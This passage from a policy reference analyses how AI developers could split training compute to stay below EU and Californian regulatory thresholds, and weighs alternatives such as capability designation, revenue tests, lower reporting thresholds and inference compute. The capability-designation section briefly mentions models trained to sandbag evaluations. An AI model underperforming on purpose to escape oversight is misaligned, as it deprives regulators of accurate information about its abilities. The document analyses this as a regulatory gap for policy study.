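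*Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that computation costs about $7 million for a model of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming a rather optimistic price for renting chips. At those rates, the model in the worked example would cost $8.4 million at the EU scale and $84 million at the California scale. Suppose that splitting the work adds 5%, an invented figure, for contracts, duplicated staff and idle chips. Splitting would then save money only if compliance cost more than $420,000 in the EU example, $4.2 million in the Californian one, or $17.5 million for the model of 5 × 10^26. Unlike the cost of splitting, much of the cost of compliance, such as writing a report, doesn't grow with the model.

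A company that already has a model above the threshold saves even less by splitting, because it has already written its safety framework and hired people to run the evaluations. A company whose first or only model is slightly over the threshold has the strongest motive to split. In California, if its revenue is $500 million or less, it would avoid little more than transparency and incident reports. In the EU, it would avoid all the systemic-risk duties, which apply regardless of revenue. But the maximum EU fine is at least €15 million, more than the whole computing bill for the 12-unit model. A well-advised company would therefore avoid splits whose parts the rules already count together and look for a gap in the rules, such as the one left by the one-third test.

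Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a good reason to expect little outright concealment. But a company could use a gap in the rules without lying, and it might care more about keeping its plans private than about the cost of filing a report.

The number of developers with a motive to stay under the threshold is likely to grow. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a 10^25 FLOP training run keeps getting cheaper, while evaluations may not. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. For many of the new developers, compliance could be a noticeable share of the budget.

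### Designation by capability or reach

The AI Act has two ways to classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that this might cover a distilled model that is nearly as capable as its larger teacher. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

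Designation works well against a split between stages because the Commission assesses the finished model. It also works against a series of small releases, provided someone tests the latest version. When two companies share the training, the Commission still has to decide which of them is the provider. Suppose an independent company adds 2.5 units of compute to an 8-unit model, within the one-third limit. If that training gave the model new high-impact capabilities, the company could hardly claim that the change was insignificant. Designation could therefore cover some of the cases that the one-third test misses.

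The main drawback is delay, because a developer can estimate compute before training, but nobody can reliably measure a model's capabilities until it exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there is no standard testing method, that small changes in a prompt can alter the results, and that it is much harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A developer could choose favourable tests, train the model to underperform during testing (which researchers call sandbagging), or save the most capable version for an update after the Commission has finished its assessment.

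Reach is easier to measure but also easier to divide. A provider could sell one model under two names, each with 6,000 business users, and argue that neither product has 10,000. It could also sell through a reseller that holds the customers' accounts. The Commission could respond by counting all users of the same underlying model together, much as it counts compute. But a user count would still miss a model on the day of its release, when it has no users, and may never capture one that its developer uses only internally.

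California considered adding a capability test to its definition of a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047 that included any model reasonably expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The test would have covered a split model without anyone having to add up the compute used for its parts, but developers would have had to predict performance before training. The legislature dropped the wording from the final bill.

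### Tests based on the company

SB 53's revenue test cannot catch splitting by itself, because it applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under the law.

Revenue or spending could instead be an independent trigger. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an entity-based approach, in which the law would regulate the company that develops frontier AI, and a measure such as its research spending would determine whether it is covered. Splitting training across stages or releases wouldn't help the company avoid its duties, because they wouldn't depend on how it counted any model's compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats every threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can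 be measured. Revenue and spending are easy to measure from company accounts, but they are weaker indicators of danger, since a company can spend heavily on research and produce only harmless models.

Companies can still divide the work between themselves. Two unrelated partners with $400 million each in revenue would both stay below SB 53's $500 million limit. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so if a developer first exceeds the limit in 2027, the heavier duties begin in 2028. A laboratory with no revenue can train a very large model without meeting the test. A research-spending test would cover that laboratory, but the laboratory could stay under the threshold by having a partner pay for the data or by moving a large purchase from December to January.

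Ball made a related argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. American banking law regulates banks partly by size, and companies generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, which companies want to cut anyway, so a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. This is a good argument for a revenue test but a weaker one for a research-spending test, since research is also a cost.

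A law can also set a spending threshold for each model. The final version of Senate Bill 1047 covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, the model in the worked example would have cost $84 million and would not have been covered. At the $100 million Pistillo and Villalobos cite for the same amount of compute, it would have cost $120 million and been covered. As chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold also lets larger models go uncovered, and a developer can split spending between runs as easily as compute.

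### Reporting below the main threshold

A legislature could add a second, lower threshold at which developers would only have to report the training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to monitor compute below the legal threshold so that regulators can spot developers who split their training or outsource it.

Proposals for international agreements suggest how far below the main threshold a second one could be set. Three of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training above one threshold and require a licence or monitoring above another that is a hundredth as high. One of the three also has a separate limit for post-training, at a tenth of its main limit. These lower thresholds do more than require reports, but a reporting threshold set equally far below the main one would make splitting much harder. To keep every part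 of the model in the worked example out of the reports, a developer would need at least 12 parts if the reporting threshold were a tenth of the main one, and at least 120 if it were a hundredth.

The reporting rule should use the running total. If a reporting threshold of 1 unit applied to each stage separately, a developer would report all three stages of the worked model but none of the half-unit updates in the earlier example. Requiring the developer to report every further stage once the lineage's total has passed 1 unit would capture those updates too.

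Customer checks at cloud companies have the same weakness if the compute threshold for them is too high. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Senate Bill 1047 would have required these checks only when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. A customer that rented 8 units from one company and 4 from another would have avoided a check at either company.

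The extra work for regulators seems manageable at California's scale. If the forecast for 2028 is right, lowering the reporting threshold to 10^25 operations would roughly double the number of models above it, from 81 to 165. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A lower threshold wouldn't change that, but it would let a regulator compare the reports of two companies that had trained the same model.

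| Trigger | Split between stages | Split between parties | Split between releases | How a developer could divide or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or reach | Covered | Covered once the regulator identifies the provider | Covered if someone tests the latest version | Underperform in tests, add abilities later, spread users over several products |
| Revenue or research spending, independent of compute | Covered | Missed if each partner is below the limit | Covered | Share the project, move spending to another year |
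| Lower reporting threshold | Reported | Reported by each party above the lower threshold | Reported if the rule uses the running total | Use many more parts, leave runs out |

If splitting is the only concern, the lower reporting threshold is the best addition. It gives the regulator an early record, and an honest developer has little reason to avoid a duty that only involves filing a form. Designation takes time and expert staff, so it is more useful as a reserve power for models that the thresholds miss. A company test suits duties that concern the whole company, such as maintaining a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers.

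### The dispute over compute thresholds

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) expects existing thresholds to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Some very large models now do worse than small ones. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B. These comparisons somewhat overstate the case against compute, because they sort models by size, and developers often use more compute to train small models on far more text.

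Little of this criticism concerns splitting. Hooker lists five problems with using FLOP as a measure:

- Developers can improve a model after training.
- It is hard to track compute when a model passes from one developer to another.
- It is unclear how to count models made of several parts.
- The risk may come from a whole system rather than one model.
- Different fields, such as language and biology, need very different amounts of compute.

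The second problem is about splitting, and the Commission's lifecycle and initialisation rules now deal with much of it. The third is partly about splitting. The Commission's rule on merged models covers part of it, but a developer could also train several models separately and combine only their answers, which is a form of ensemble. These models share no weights, so neither the Commission's rule on weights nor the anti-avoidance clause in the previous part of this reference would count them together.

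Most of Ball's essay is about efficiency. He cites an openly available Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. He thinks regulators have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold, it will apply only to the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation but would accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

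Efficiency gains reduce counted compute much more than a typical split does. Counting only the largest stage of the worked model reduces its total from 12 units to 8, a factor of 1.5. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result every nine months, as earlier research estimated, they have reduced it by a factor of about 8.6 in the 28 months since the EU adopted the AI Act. A result that took 10^25 FLOP in June 2024 would now take roughly 1.2 × 10^24. No aggregation rule can correct for this, because the developer hasn't left any compute out.

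Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that better algorithms are ordinary progress, not circumvention. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model. They argue that a crude measure is fair as a first filter if it triggers only modest duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says that compute alone should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Other laws use similar filters. In the United States, ecological risk assessors first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and the EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

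Transformer argues that without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford. Some alternatives, such as the number of users, can also be measured only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

A crude filter can still be useful, as the defenders argue, and no other measure is as easy to estimate before training as compute. But the critics are right that a low compute total doesn't make a model safe. Hooker's alternative would cover the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. It would adjust to progress automatically, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals released.

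Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. This rule would make it easy to stay under the threshold by splitting training between stages. The worked model would count as 8 units however much later training the developer added. The advice was reasonable in 2024, but for at least one coding model, Cursor's Composer 2.5, later training has since used far more compute than the original run.

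### Compute spent after training

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. A model can often give better answers if it spends more computation on each one, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts and choosing the best. A developer could therefore train a smaller model and make up some of the difference by using more computation at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute-threshold regime bases its duties on training, not inference.

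Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25. For most tasks the gains level off after that, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. These figures come mainly from research published in 2023 and 2024, and the ratios may differ for newer models.

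They propose converting unusually high inference into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. Such a conversion can easily go wrong. In their own example, they raise the inference compute of a model trained with 10^24 operations from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request and call this three orders of magnitude, but it is four. Even a correct conversion would face the objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the threshold would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. If the weights are public, the developer can't control how much inference anyone uses.

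High inference costs limit this route for mass-market products more than they prevent serious misuse. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 1,000 times the compute costs $10, and few people would pay that for help with an email. But someone planning a cyberattack might need only a few very good answers, and a laboratory might pay for them in its own research.

It is less clear how far the industry has moved from training to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute and predicts that inference's share will grow. But that ratio is weak evidence about capability, because serving more customers uses more inference without making any single answer better. The paper also reports that the extra training needed to benefit from longer reasoning can use very little compute. This is a bigger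 problem for a threshold, because a model could become much more capable while its training total hardly changed.

A cumulative compute total includes reinforcement learning, so it can still account for training compute as developers shift towards that stage. The total may become harder to interpret, though, because a unit of compute spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model by a different amount from a unit spent on pretraining.

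A cumulative count of training compute should remain useful for finding frontier developers for as long as the most capable models are also among those trained with the most compute. But a count below the threshold is already poor evidence that a model is harmless. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of about 2.5 each year, so a legislature that wants the threshold to track capability should review it annually. Between reviews, a regulator with designation powers can test models below the threshold, and it should allow them as much inference compute as a determined user could afford.
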